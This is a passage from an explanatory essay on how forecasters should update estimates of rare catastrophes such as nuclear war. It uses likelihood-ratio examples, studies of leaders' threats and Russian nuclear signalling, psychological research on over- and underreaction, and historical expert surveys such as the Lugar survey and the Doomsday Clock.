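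If threats precede nuclear use 60% of the time, a threat would justify a larger rise in the forecast, from 1% to 6%, only if threats occurred in fewer than one in ten other months.

Threats become weaker evidence when the speaker keeps making them and doesn't act. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the government is selective and threatens at the rates above, and gives a 10% chance that it is habitual and threatens in 60% of months, whatever it intends. In a month without nuclear use, a habitual government is twice as likely as a selective one to make a threat, so each month with a threat but no nuclear use doubles the odds that the threats are a habit.

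| Earlier months with a threat but no nuclear use | Chance that the threats are habitual | Likelihood ratio of the next threat | Forecast after that threat, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.82 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 47% | 1.36 | 1.4% |
| 6 | 88% | 1.07 | 1.1% |

A forecaster who instead doubled the odds after each of six threats would reach 39%. A long silence has the opposite effect to an empty threat and makes the next threat more informative, because a selective government is more likely than a habitual one to go a month without threatening anyone.

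Schneider's *How Russian Coercion Diminished Deterrence Shifted Nuclear Balance* cites a CSIS count of more than 200 Russian threats of nuclear use in 2022 and 2023. Desyatnikov (2026) argues in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* that Russia's nuclear threats now have much less power to shape Western policy. However, the calculation discounts only further threats of the same kind. A new speaker, a more specific condition or an unusual military movement would need its own likelihood ratio.

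Movements of nuclear forces can be much stronger evidence than a leader's words. When Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto "high combat alert" in February 2022, US officials observed no "muscle movements" in those forces, according to CSIS. Suppose observers would see warheads leaving storage in half of the months before nuclear use and in 1% of other months. Seeing such a movement would raise a 1% forecast to 34%, and seeing none would lower it to about 0.5%. If the two signals are otherwise independent, a threat without any movement leaves the forecast at about 1%.

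### Studies of leaders' statements

A researcher would find the likelihood ratio of a real leader's threats by comparing what leaders said with what they later did. The main studies instead measure how much a statement persuaded the other side or whether the speaker's side got its way.

Katagiri and Min studied what persuaded the White House during the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union was trying to force the Western powers out of West Berlin. They collected more than 18,000 documents, including diplomatic cables reporting private Soviet statements, translations of public statements, and internal White House papers. They classified a sample by hand, based on whether each passage contained a statement or perception of Soviet willingness to use force, and trained a statistical model to classify the rest. They also used newspaper reports to identify 91 hostile acts, most of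 which involved stopping military convoys.

The White House produced an average of about 2.5 documents a week that expressed concern about Soviet resolve. One additional hostile act eventually raised that number by 12% to 15%. A threatening private statement from a senior Soviet official raised it by 5% to 8%. The estimated increase from a senior official's public statement was only 2% to 3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Public statements also varied more in how threatening they were. Katagiri and Min suggest this is because officials speaking in public have to address several audiences at once.

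This ranking is a problem for outside forecasters, who usually hear only the public statements. But the study measured American beliefs, and officials could have been wrong to pay so little attention to public threats. The study also assumes that when threats and White House concern rose at about the same time, the threats helped cause the concern. The crisis itself partly supports the officials' scepticism. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, and he had withdrawn the ultimatum by the following May.

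Governments can misread actions too. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, President Richard Nixon's administration put US forces on high alert to show resolve. Many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

In *Fighting words* (2014), the political scientist Roseanne McManus measured how often and how firmly US presidents declared their resolve during 272 militarised disputes involving the United States between 1950 and 2010. The United States was more likely to prevail when its presidents made stronger statements. McManus describes this relationship as substantively significant in the abstract, but doesn't give its size there. *The Impact of Context on the Ability of Leaders to Signal Resolve* reports the largest effects for speeches to the nation and scripted remarks to the press. In *Statements of Resolve*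 (2017), McManus adds that such statements work only when the leader has the military and political ability to follow through.

These results don't show that leaders carry out their threats. If a threat works, the adversary gives way and the speaker never has to act. A credible nuclear threat could therefore make war less likely if the adversary concedes, or more likely if it refuses. A forecaster has to estimate how sincere the speaker is and how the adversary will respond.

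A threat can also be persuasive without being accurate. Yoon (2024), in *Emotion and Coercive Credibility in International Crises*, argues that a leader's anger makes threats more credible because it projects resolve. An angry speech is likely to attract more attention than a calm one. Forecasters who find the anger convincing will overreact unless angry leaders follow through more often.

### What Russia said about nuclear weapons

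The most detailed public record of nuclear signalling in the Ukraine war comes from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) and the Peace Research Center Prague. It contains more than 400 Russian and Western statements and actions from autumn 2021 to January 2025. Horovitz and Smetana (2026), in *Documentation Nuclear Escalation Dynamics*, describe an interactive timeline that places the two sides' signals together by date, and define eight categories for each side. The Russian categories, with shortened names, are:

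| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Affirming deterrence | Restating existing nuclear doctrine |
| Active coercion | New conditions for nuclear use, in the form "if you do this, we will do that" |
| Tacit signals | Actions, such as nuclear exercises and missile tests |
| Anticipated changes | Hints of a future change, such as a return to nuclear testing |
| Formal changes | Adopted changes, such as a revised doctrine or the suspension of an arms treaty |
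| Escalation risk | Warnings that the war could get out of control, with no stated intent to use nuclear weapons |
| Blame deflection | Justifying Russian steps as responses to NATO |
| De-escalation | Reassurances and offers to talk |

The Western list is similar but includes direct warnings against Russian nuclear use, assessments of Russia's nuclear posture, and condemnation of Russia for breaking nuclear norms. Its policy changes are mostly about aid to Ukraine, such as supplying longer-range weapons.

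According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New working paper*, most Russian signals belong to the escalation-risk category, meant less as explicit threats than to make the war seem uncontrollable. Western governments mostly tried to deter nuclear use, reinforce the norm against it and calm tensions.

A warning that events may spiral out of control is weak evidence of the risk because it commits the speaker to nothing. No later event can expose a bluff, and audiences can't punish the speaker for failing to act. The warning may still be true, since wars between nuclear powers can escalate by accident. But Russian officials had reason to give it whether the risk was high or low, because fear of escalation could discourage Western aid. Perkovich (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that imprecise language about nuclear weapons helps those who manipulate the danger create more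 fear.

Researchers could use these categories to test whether forecasters respond selectively, for example by comparing their responses to a formal change of doctrine and to a vague warning that received similar coverage. They would have to match the dates of the signals to a series of forecasts, which the dataset doesn't include. The coding also involves judgement. Horovitz and Smetana say they chose the items they considered relevant, and that the list is not exhaustive and omits private diplomacy unless journalists later revealed it.

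### When threats and danger rise together

Even a government that never means its threats may make more of them when the danger is greater. CSIS examined nearly 450 statements, policy announcements and military developments from the first 18 months of the war and found that Russia escalated its nuclear signalling after battlefield setbacks. Its signalling peaked in October 2022, when Ukrainian forces were advancing and the Russian army appeared close to collapse. CSIS judged that the risk of nuclear use was probably highest then too.

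On 23 October, Russian officials began warning that Ukraine was about to use a dirty bomb, a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material. They had made similar accusations since the start of the invasion, but this time they made many more, appeared to coordinate them, and described the attack as imminent. Western governments feared that Russia was preparing a pretext for using a nuclear weapon. The warnings ended within days, and on 2 November the Russian foreign ministry reaffirmed that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war.

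If military defeat makes both threats and nuclear use more likely, a threat's value as evidence depends on what the forecaster already knows. Suppose Russia's army is in trouble in 20% of months, and the chance of nuclear use is 3% in those months and 0.5% in the others, for an average of 1%. Suppose also that officials make threats in 80% of the bad months and 20% of the good ones, without revealing anything about their intentions. Half of all threats then come in bad months, so a forecaster who knows nothing about the fighting should raise their estimate from 1% to 1.75% after hearing one. A forecaster who already knows that the army is in trouble should stay at 3%.

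The first forecaster is right to treat the speech as new information about the war, but the second has already raised the forecast because of the defeat and would count it twice by raising the forecast again.

Russian setbacks did not always lead to nuclear threats. Russia abandoned the city of Kherson in November 2022, a serious defeat, yet Williams, Hartigan and colleagues (2023), in *Deter and Divide*, describe the Kremlin as playing down the nuclear risk that month. They think international warnings, including from India and China, may have contributed to the change. CSIS relied on Russian rhetoric, battlefield events and press reports and had no independent measure of the danger, so its work can't establish how closely the rhetoric tracked the true risk.

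### Threats and acts in the newspapers

Researchers can follow threats over a much longer period by counting newspaper articles. Caldara and Iacoviello's *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (2022) builds a monthly index from the share of articles that discuss wars, terrorism and international tension. One version uses ten American, British and Canadian newspapers and starts in 1985, and another uses three American papers and starts in 1900. A computer searches the articles for combinations of words, such as "war" within two words of "risk" for an index of threats, and "war" within two words of "began" for an index of acts.

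The indices of threats and acts often move separately, with a correlation of 0.45 since 1985. Deaths in war correlate more strongly with acts (0.83) than with threats (0.46). Using US data from 1986 to 2019, Caldara and Iacoviello found that an unexpected rise in acts leads to a sharp rise in threats, whereas an unexpected rise in threats leads to only a small, brief rise in acts. A threat can still do economic damage without being carried out, because increases in either index lead to similar falls in business investment and hours worked, though the effects of acts last longer.

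Individual crises show why the average relationship is weak. Coverage of threats jumped in September 1938, a year before the Second World War, and in August 1990, five months before the Gulf War. It also jumped during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which ended peacefully. Coverage before the First World War showed little sign that war was coming.

In *The Pricing of Geopolitical Tensions over a Century*, Gonçalves, Melone and Ricciardi (2025) found that the threat index rises ahead of major conflicts and tracks professional risk ratings and surveys of fund managers better than the index of acts does. Investors also demanded higher returns on assets exposed to threats. Among the explanations the researchers compared, a changing risk of disaster fitted the data better than overreaction did. This is some evidence that investors are sensible to respond to threats, although most of the disasters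 that concern them are far smaller than a nuclear war.

This seems to conflict with the Berlin study, in which actions had much more influence than words, but the two studies define threats differently. About 44% of the articles in the newspaper threat index qualify because they mention military build-ups, including blockades and mobilisations. Katagiri and Min would count a blockade as an action. The index also includes journalists' own speculation, so it can't isolate the effect of leaders' statements.

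Heavy coverage does not always mean greater danger either. The nuclear part of the threat index peaked in August 1963, not during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The news that month was a treaty banning most nuclear tests, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August. A forecaster who relied on the amount of nuclear coverage would have become most worried as relations were improving.

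### Warnings from scientists and company heads

Scientists and company heads who warn of a catastrophe may also know things that the public doesn't. A virologist may have seen unpublished results, and the head of an AI company can see how a model behaves before its release. But they can gain from what they say, since a warning can attract research money or encourage rules that burden competitors, and a denial can protect sales. Katagiri and Min note that governments in a crisis have incentives to misrepresent their resolve, and the same problem arises whenever a listener can't check what the speaker knows.

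The strength of a leader's statement as evidence depends partly on whether the leader benefits from making it. An executive who calls the company's own product dangerous may be speaking against the company's interests, or may be advertising how powerful the product is. Delaying a profitable release is better evidence of sincere concern, because an executive who wasn't worried would have little reason to give up the money. Signing an open letter usually requires a much smaller sacrifice. If the signatories have all read the same research, a thousand signatures provide far less than a thousand times the evidence of one. If the speaker publishes the underlying results, forecasters can judge those directly.

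## How vivid news and fixed beliefs distort an update

A forecaster may know who made a threat and why, and still revise a forecast too much or too little in response. Psychologists have been collecting evidence of both errors since the 1960s. Vivid news tends to make people revise too much, while existing beliefs tend to make them revise too little.

### Judging by what comes to mind

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they called availability. In one experiment they played people a recorded list of names, with either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 listeners who said afterwards whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

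Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because common things are easier to remember, but it fails when fame, recency or press coverage makes rare things memorable. In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans which of two causes of death was more common. Most chose tornadoes over asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many people. About 80% chose accidents over strokes, although strokes killed nearly twice as many. Barbara Combs and Slovic then compared judgements like these with the contents of two American newspapers. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents did, yet the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases, and the public's mistakes resembled the papers' emphasis. This doesn't prove that the coverage caused the mistakes, since editors and the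 public may find the same deaths striking.

No war has been fought in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so people think of films, drills and near misses instead. A new threat doesn't change how many such wars have happened, but it makes one easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman expected ease of imagining to affect judgments of probability much as ease of recall does.

Detail also makes an event easier to imagine. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would suspend relations. The second event can't be more probable than the first, because it can't happen without the first.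 But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for an invasion and a suspension together, and 0.14% for a suspension alone.

A scenario can justify a higher forecast if it describes a route to disaster that the forecaster had overlooked, but the forecast should rise by no more than the probability of that route. If a panel reads a story about a war that begins with a cyberattack, and its forecast of war from any cause rises by two percentage points, its members should give that particular story at least a 2% chance.

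### Availability cascades

In 1999, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein extended the idea from individuals to societies. They described an "availability cascade", in which people who often hear a danger mentioned find it more plausible and mention it themselves, so more people hear of it. Some repeat the claim because they take other people's concern as evidence, and others because they don't want to seem ignorant or callous. Activists and officials who understand this can start a cascade on purpose.

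A standard economic model shows how the first motive can mislead people who reason perfectly well. Suppose a risk is equally likely to have risen or fallen, and each analyst in a group privately reads a different report that is right two times in three. The analysts announce "risen" or "fallen" in turn, and anyone who is undecided trusts their own report. If the first two say "risen", the third should say so too, even if the third report points the other way, because two reports outweigh one. The fourth analyst therefore learns nothing from the third, and everyone afterwards also says "risen". If the risk has fallen, the first two reports will both be wrong one time in nine, and a hundred analysts may then agree on the wrong answer.

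*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) notes that a group can overreact in this way even if none of its members does. Stating probabilities offers some protection. In the model, a third analyst would say 89% if their report agreed with the first two and 67% if it disagreed, so later analysts could tell which it was. They could not if people passed on only the direction of the change, as a headline does.

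Kuran and Sunstein relied on case histories, such as the 1978 alarm over chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State. They argued that public fear there was much greater than the evidence of harm justified. Case histories can show that fear and publicity grew together, but they can't show how much fear there would have been without the publicity.

### Whether professionals are immune

The analysts in Istanbul were swayed by a good story. The main test of whether professionals also respond to vivid news that has no bearing on their forecast comes from the stock market. Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller (2024), in *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs*, analysed 16,214 answers to a Yale University survey of wealthy individuals and institutional investors. Respondents estimate the probability of a catastrophic stock market crash in the United States, like those of October 1929 or October 1987,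 within six months.

The investors' average answer was 19.3%, whereas the historical frequency of such crashes implies 1.7% at most. Goetzmann and colleagues also used the prices of options, contracts whose value depends on future share prices, to calculate the market-implied probability of a fall of at least 15% over six months, which averaged 6.2%. A gradual fall of 15% is more likely than a sudden crash, so the investors' answers should have been lower than the option-based estimate, but they were about 13 percentage points higher.

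The researchers scored the tone of *Wall Street Journal* articles about the stock market and found that investors gave higher crash estimates when coverage was gloomier. To roughly separate fear from market conditions, they then subtracted the option-based estimate from each answer. Once they also allowed for the investors' own mood, the link with press tone was no longer statistically significant. Journalists and investors may mostly have been reacting to the same trouble in the market.

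Mood was a better predictor of the gap between an investor's estimate and the market's. A language model scored the comments that investors wrote on their forms, and gloomier comments were associated with a larger gap. A typical (one-standard-deviation) worsening in tone was associated with 2.7 extra percentage points for comments of average emotional intensity and 5.4 for more intense ones. But someone who already expects a crash will naturally write a gloomy comment, so this doesn't show that mood raised the estimates.

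Small earthquakes provide a cleaner test because they have no obvious bearing on the national stock market. In a 1983 experiment that Goetzmann and colleagues describe, Eric Johnson and Tversky found that people who read a sad newspaper story about one cause of death also gave higher estimates for unrelated risks. Goetzmann and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory by matching investors' postcodes to earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 to 5.5, which people can feel but which rarely do much damage. These earthquakes do attract attention. Local Google searches for "earthquake" rose in the week after one, although the effect had disappeared by the second week.

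Individual investors who lived within 30 miles of a moderate earthquake in the previous 30 days gave crash estimates 2.1 percentage points higher, after adjusting for market conditions and for how often earthquakes struck the area. Individual investors near a shop that had just sold a winning lottery ticket gave estimates 2.5 points lower. Among institutional investors, neither event had a statistically significant effect.

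In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, individuals in counties with more deaths also gave higher estimates, by 1.7 points for each standard deviation increase in deaths. Institutional investors' estimates did not rise in this way. This comparison is harder to interpret than the earthquake one, because a local epidemic might give an investor information about the economy.

The professionals were not necessarily immune. Their average estimates were also high, which the earthquakes can't explain. Only about 6% of all respondents had a recent moderate earthquake nearby, so the survey could have missed a small effect among the institutions. It also samples different people each month, so it can be used to compare investors in different places at the same time, but not to track changes in one person's forecast. The question's alarming wording might also have raised estimates, but when the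 researchers gave 500 online participants randomly chosen versions, dropping the word "catastrophic" or the dates of past crashes made no significant difference.

Judging by the study, irrelevant news explains a small part of the error. An earthquake added two points to estimates that were already about 13 points above the market's.

### Why people also move too little

In experiments with bags of poker chips, which the psychologist Ward Edwards and others ran in the 1960s, people instead reacted too little to evidence. One bag contains 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another contains the reverse. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one. Eight are red and four are blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. With four more reds than blues, the odds are about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%.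 Most people say between 70% and 80%. Edwards called this tendency to move in the right direction but not far enough conservatism.

Investors also seem to react too little at first when a company announces its profits. The share price often keeps drifting in the direction of its first jump.

People have a stake in a forecast they have already made, and they sometimes hold on to it despite evidence that it was wrong. Psychologists call this "belief perseverance". Atanasov and colleagues found slight signs of it in the tournament that produced the superforecasters. On average, 19% of a forecaster's entries repeated the previous number, which can be correct when nothing relevant has happened. Forecasters who did this more often were slightly less accurate on other questions. An otherwise average forecaster had a predicted Brier score of 0.37 with a high rate of repetition and 0.35 with a low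 rate.

Someone who has made a vague public prediction can defend it without giving a new number. They can say that the event almost happened or will happen eventually, as Philip Tetlock's experts did. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) argues that scoring explicit forecasts makes such defences harder to use.

A forecaster may also privately change their mind and not report it. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) surveys economic models of what experts choose to reveal, including cases where the listener is judging the expert's ability. In 1996 the economists Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole showed how being judged this way could lead the same person to overreact to new information early in a career and underreact later. Newcomers exaggerate what they have just learned, because a bold move suggests that they know something others don't. Later they change too little, because a large revision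 would suggest that their earlier judgement was poor.

Direct evidence for this is mixed. Also in 1996, Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann tested related models on professional forecasts of US Treasury bill rates. If forecasters were protecting their reputations, their errors should have made them look like the most accurate forecasters. Their errors made them look like the least accurate ones instead, which suggested ordinary mistakes in judgement. But Atanasov and colleagues describe a study of company experts who adjusted forecasts from statistical models. Large adjustments improved the forecasts and small ones made them worse, possibly because the experts made small changes mainly to look attentive.

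### Weak and strong evidence

Whether people overreact or underreact may depend on the strength of the evidence. Most laboratory studies found underreaction, but Augenblick and colleagues noticed that these studies had rarely tested weak evidence. One review covered more than 500 versions of experiments like Edwards's, and none used a signal that was right less than 60% of the time.

Their own experiment, with 500 people recruited online, used two decks of cards. In one version, diamonds make up 60% of the green deck and 40% of the purple deck. A computer picks a deck at random and shows the participant one card from it. If the card is a diamond, the probability that the deck is green should rise from 50% to 60%. The researchers used 16 signal strengths, from barely informative cards to cards that pointed to the right deck 95% of the time.

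Participants treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were, and the strong ones as weaker than they were. The changeover came at signals that were right about 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. If *S* is the natural logarithm of the true likelihood ratio, participants behaved on average as if it were 0.88 × *S*^0.76. Applying that formula to a forecast that starts at 1% gives the following:

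| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people would act on | Correct new forecast | Forecast people would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 1.10% | 1.16% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 3.54 | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 16.8% | 7.1% |

The participants all started at 50%, so the last two columns extend the formula to a starting point that the experiment did not test. If the formula holds there, the largest error comes from underreacting to strong evidence. A single weak report makes almost no difference, but weak reports arrive every day and their effects add up. Ten independent reports of danger, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, should raise a 1% forecast to 2.6%. Someone who overreacts to each would reach 4.2%.

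Whether news arrives piece by piece or all at once could also matter. Participants who saw three cards at once gave them less weight than a single card that supported the same conclusion. A forecaster who follows a crisis hour by hour might therefore become more alarmed than one who reads the same facts in a monthly summary. However, participants always saw the single cards first, so they may just have become more cautious with practice.

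Augenblick and colleagues think people are unsure how strong a piece of evidence is and assume a typical strength, which makes weak evidence look stronger and strong evidence look weaker. The results support this explanation, since participants who did better on a short test of reflective thinking made smaller errors in both directions, and errors shrank over the 12 rounds. People who said they followed the news closely also overreacted less to weak signals. Most participants paid for at least one card when the cards were too weak to be worth the price, and 81% bought too few of the strongest cards.

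Prices in real markets showed a similar pattern. The researchers examined bets on more than 20,000 sporting events and 955 sets of options on the S&P 500 share index. News is usually weaker evidence about a distant outcome than about a near one, so they used the time remaining as a stand-in for the strength of the evidence. Prices moved too much early on, too little near the end of a match, and too little or about the right amount in the last two weeks of an option. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so they are an imperfect record of beliefs. Still, the results suggest that catastrophe forecasts, most of which have distant deadlines, are more likely to move too much in ordinary times and too little when something decisive happens.

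### What accurate forecasters do

Mellers and colleagues had listed frequent updating among the main signs of an accurate forecaster. Atanasov and colleagues added the size of the updates to that list. They studied 515 people who answered 481 questions between 2011 and 2015 without seeing each other's forecasts. To avoid circular reasoning, they measured each person's updating habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half.

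The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, the original and one update, and the update was 20 percentage points. Superforecasters, whom the researchers analysed separately, made about five forecasts per question and moved 11 points at a time. The researchers also divided the 515 into four groups by whether their updates were more or less frequent, and larger or smaller, than the median:

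| Updating habit | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.29 |
| Large and frequent | 0.37 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.39 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.43 |

Small updates and frequent updates are linked to accuracy for different reasons. People who made small updates mostly had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent updaters started no better than anyone else but improved as a question went on. They also logged in more often and clicked on more news links. The benefit of updating more often may level off, since frequency did not clearly predict accuracy among superforecasters, who already updated often.

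Telling people to make smaller updates would probably not help. When the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts with updates 30% smaller, the final forecasts became up to 4% less accurate. Making updates 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy by only 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have scored better with larger updates, and 25% with smaller ones.

That suggests slight underreaction, yet by Augenblick and Rabin's measure the same forecasts moved too much, except among people who revised in small steps. Both results can hold because the recalculation scored only the last forecast on each question, while Augenblick and Rabin's measure adds up every change along the way. A forecaster can move back and forth too much in the early weeks and still end up not having moved far enough toward the right answer, as the card experiment would also lead us to expect.

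Training had a modest effect on these habits. The tournament's organisers randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of instruction in starting from base rates and averaging estimates from several sources. Trained forecasters updated their forecasts in steps about 12% smaller and were 8% to 10% more accurate. The researchers attributed roughly 29% of the accuracy gain to the smaller steps, with a plausible range of 9% to 55%.

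These findings are hard to apply to a forecast near zero. A rise from 1% to 6% after a speech is only five percentage points, less than half of a superforecaster's usual step, but it multiplies the odds by about six, which is justified only if the speech is strong evidence. For catastrophe forecasts, step size is better measured as a change in the odds.

### What to expect in a catastrophe forecast

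Each mechanism predicts a different pattern:

| Mechanism | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Availability | The forecast rises after vivid events, even irrelevant ones, and falls as coverage fades |
| Detailed scenarios | The forecast for a broad event rises by more than the probability of the scenario just described |
| Cascades | Forecasters who see each other's views converge, while isolated ones stay apart |
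| Conservatism | The forecast moves the right way but not far enough, and may keep drifting |
| Commitment | People who have already published a number move less than newcomers who see the same evidence |
| Reputation | Signed forecasts differ from anonymous ones |
| Misjudged strength | The forecast moves too much after speeches and too little after decisive events |

The checks on size, speed, reversal and selectivity can separate some of these errors, but the errors can also cancel out. Panel members who are frightened by a speech but reluctant to abandon last month's forecast might revise it by about the right amount for the wrong reasons.

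Commitment to a belief can also make a forecast too high, if it stops the forecaster from lowering the number as a year passes without incident.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from events far more common than catastrophes. The card players started at 50%, and half of the tournament's questions closed within 81 days. Those questions also tended to develop gradually, and Atanasov and colleagues caution that small updates may be less useful where sudden large changes are common. This could apply to a nuclear crisis or a new virus.

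The stock-crash survey is the closest to a forecast of catastrophe because it concerns a rare disaster, but its average answer was still 19%. From that starting point, the extra 2.1 points after an earthquake are equivalent to evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.14. If fear multiplies the odds by the same factor at every probability, it would raise a 1% forecast of nuclear war only to 1.14%. If it adds the same number of points, it would raise the forecast to 3.1%. The survey's average effect is consistent with either.

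## Nuclear forecasts from 1945 to 2021: decades without nuclear use

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war between the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945 and the end of 2021. Forecasters who raise their estimates after alarming events have to lower them a little when nothing happens, so those 76 years should have lowered nuclear forecasts. It is hard to tell whether they did, because few people recorded a probability in that period and fewer revisited it.

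Some of the best-known predictions did not give probabilities. In December 1960 the British physicist and novelist C. P. Snow told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at most. He called this a certainty if the powers reached no agreement on nuclear tests and the arms race continued. He also expected China and several other countries to have bombs within six years. China tested one in 1964, but no other newcomer had done so by the end of 1966, and over the ten years after his speech bombs exploded only in tests. Snow could have argued that the 1963 test-ban treaty meant his condition had not been met, although the treaty still allowed underground tests and the arms race went on.

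The odds that President Kennedy and McGeorge Bundy gave for the Cuban Missile Crisis were retrospective estimates rather than forecasts. Scouras notes in *Framing the Questions* that Kennedy told an aide his figure after the crisis had ended, and that Bundy published his in 1988. Kennedy was estimating the chance of war, while Bundy was estimating the chance of nuclear war. Neither knew about an incident that became public only in 2002. A Soviet submarine captain, under attack from American depth charges, had reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo before another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

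### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security. The 85 who replied included former defence secretaries and weapons inspectors. Lugar (2005) warned in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* that the survey was not a scientific poll, but he had tried to recruit from both the political right and left, and he promised not to attribute individual answers.

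| Question | Median | Average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack anywhere within 5 years | 10% | 16.4% | None |
| Nuclear attack anywhere within 10 years | 20% | 29.2% | None |
| Radioactive "dirty bomb" affecting a major part of a city within 10 years | 40% | 39.8% | None |
| New nuclear-armed states within 5 years | 2 | 1.8 | One at most |
| New nuclear-armed states within 10 years | 4 | 4.0 | One at most |
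| New nuclear-armed states within 20 years | 6 | 7.5 | One at most |

The possible newcomer was North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006. It had already announced in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons, so some respondents may not have counted it as new.

A decade without a nuclear attack is weak evidence here too, since it is only about 1.2 times as likely if the true probability of an attack was 1% as if it was 20%. The forecasts of new nuclear states are easier to judge. Nearly all respondents were too pessimistic, with only eight of 77 expecting fewer than two new nuclear states in ten years and only three of 63 expecting fewer than two in twenty.

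Respondents had recently seen both strong evidence and vivid events. The attacks of 11 September 2001 showed that terrorists wanted to kill thousands of people, and investigators had uncovered the black market in nuclear technology run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. The Khan network was directly relevant to whether terrorists or new states could get a bomb, while the attacks were mostly relevant to what terrorists would do with one. About 79% of respondents thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out a nuclear attack. Lugar had no matching survey from before 2001, so nobody can tell how much the attacks or the Khan discovery had changed respondents' views.

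Nearly four-fifths also said their country spent too little on preventing proliferation, and none said it spent too much. That gave them a motive to give alarming estimates, but people who sincerely believed the risk was high would also want more spending.

Scouras thought the disagreement mattered more than the average. Asked for the probability of a nuclear attack within ten years, one respondent answered 0% and four answered 100%, and the standard deviation was about 26 percentage points. Answers also clustered oddly between 50% and 59%. Lugar had not asked for reasons, so it is unclear whether those respondents had calculated a probability or just meant that they didn't know.

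Later writers often quoted the 29.2% figure without these cautions and sometimes changed its meaning. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) reproduces a passage that describes the figure as the probability of a nuclear attack on the United States, although Lugar asked about an attack anywhere in the world.

Individual forecasts of nuclear terrorism from the same years were even further apart. Former defence secretary William Perry gave a 50% chance within a decade, and the physicist David Albright gave less than 1%. In 2007 Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, told a congressional hearing that the risk was 10% to 20% a year. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a nuclear policy blog, objected that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years, and suggested a figure about a tenth as high.

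No nuclear weapon was used in the next ten years. The chance of that was 11% if the risk was 20% a year, 35% if it was 10% a year, and 99% under Albright's forecast of 1% per decade. The outcome was therefore three to nine times as likely under Albright's forecast as under Garwin's. Years without nuclear use can discredit a very high forecast fairly quickly, but it takes many more of them to distinguish between two low ones.

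### The Doomsday Clock

The longest series of expert judgements about nuclear danger is the Doomsday Clock, which uses minutes to midnight instead of probabilities. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, put the clock on its cover in 1947, with midnight standing for catastrophe. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, chose seven minutes to midnight because it "suited my eye", according to the magazine's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, chose the later settings until he died in 1973, when a science and security board took over, as Physics World reports. The board consults a group of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates.

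The magazine has moved the hands 27 times and given a reason each time. The table groups the moves by main reason, but the grouping is approximate because some moves had several. Settings are in minutes to midnight unless marked otherwise.

| Main reason | Moves away from midnight | Moves towards midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Arms treaties | 1963 (7 to 12), 1969 (7 to 10), 1972 (10 to 12), 1988 (3 to 6), 1991 (10 to 17) | None |
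| Nuclear tests | None | 1949 (7 to 3), 1953 (3 to 2), 1974 (12 to 9), 1998 (14 to 9), 2007 (7 to 5) |
| Wars, arms build-ups and the political climate | 1960 (2 to 7), 1990 (6 to 10), 2010 (5 to 6) | 1968 (12 to 7), 1980 (9 to 7), 1981 (7 to 4), 1984 (4 to 3), 1995 (17 to 14), 2002 (9 to 7), 2012 (6 to 5), 2015 (5 to 3), 2017 (3 to 2.5), 2018 (2.5 to 2), 2020 (2 minutes to 100 seconds), 2023 (100 to 90 seconds), 2025 (90 to 89 seconds), 2026 (89 to 85 seconds) |

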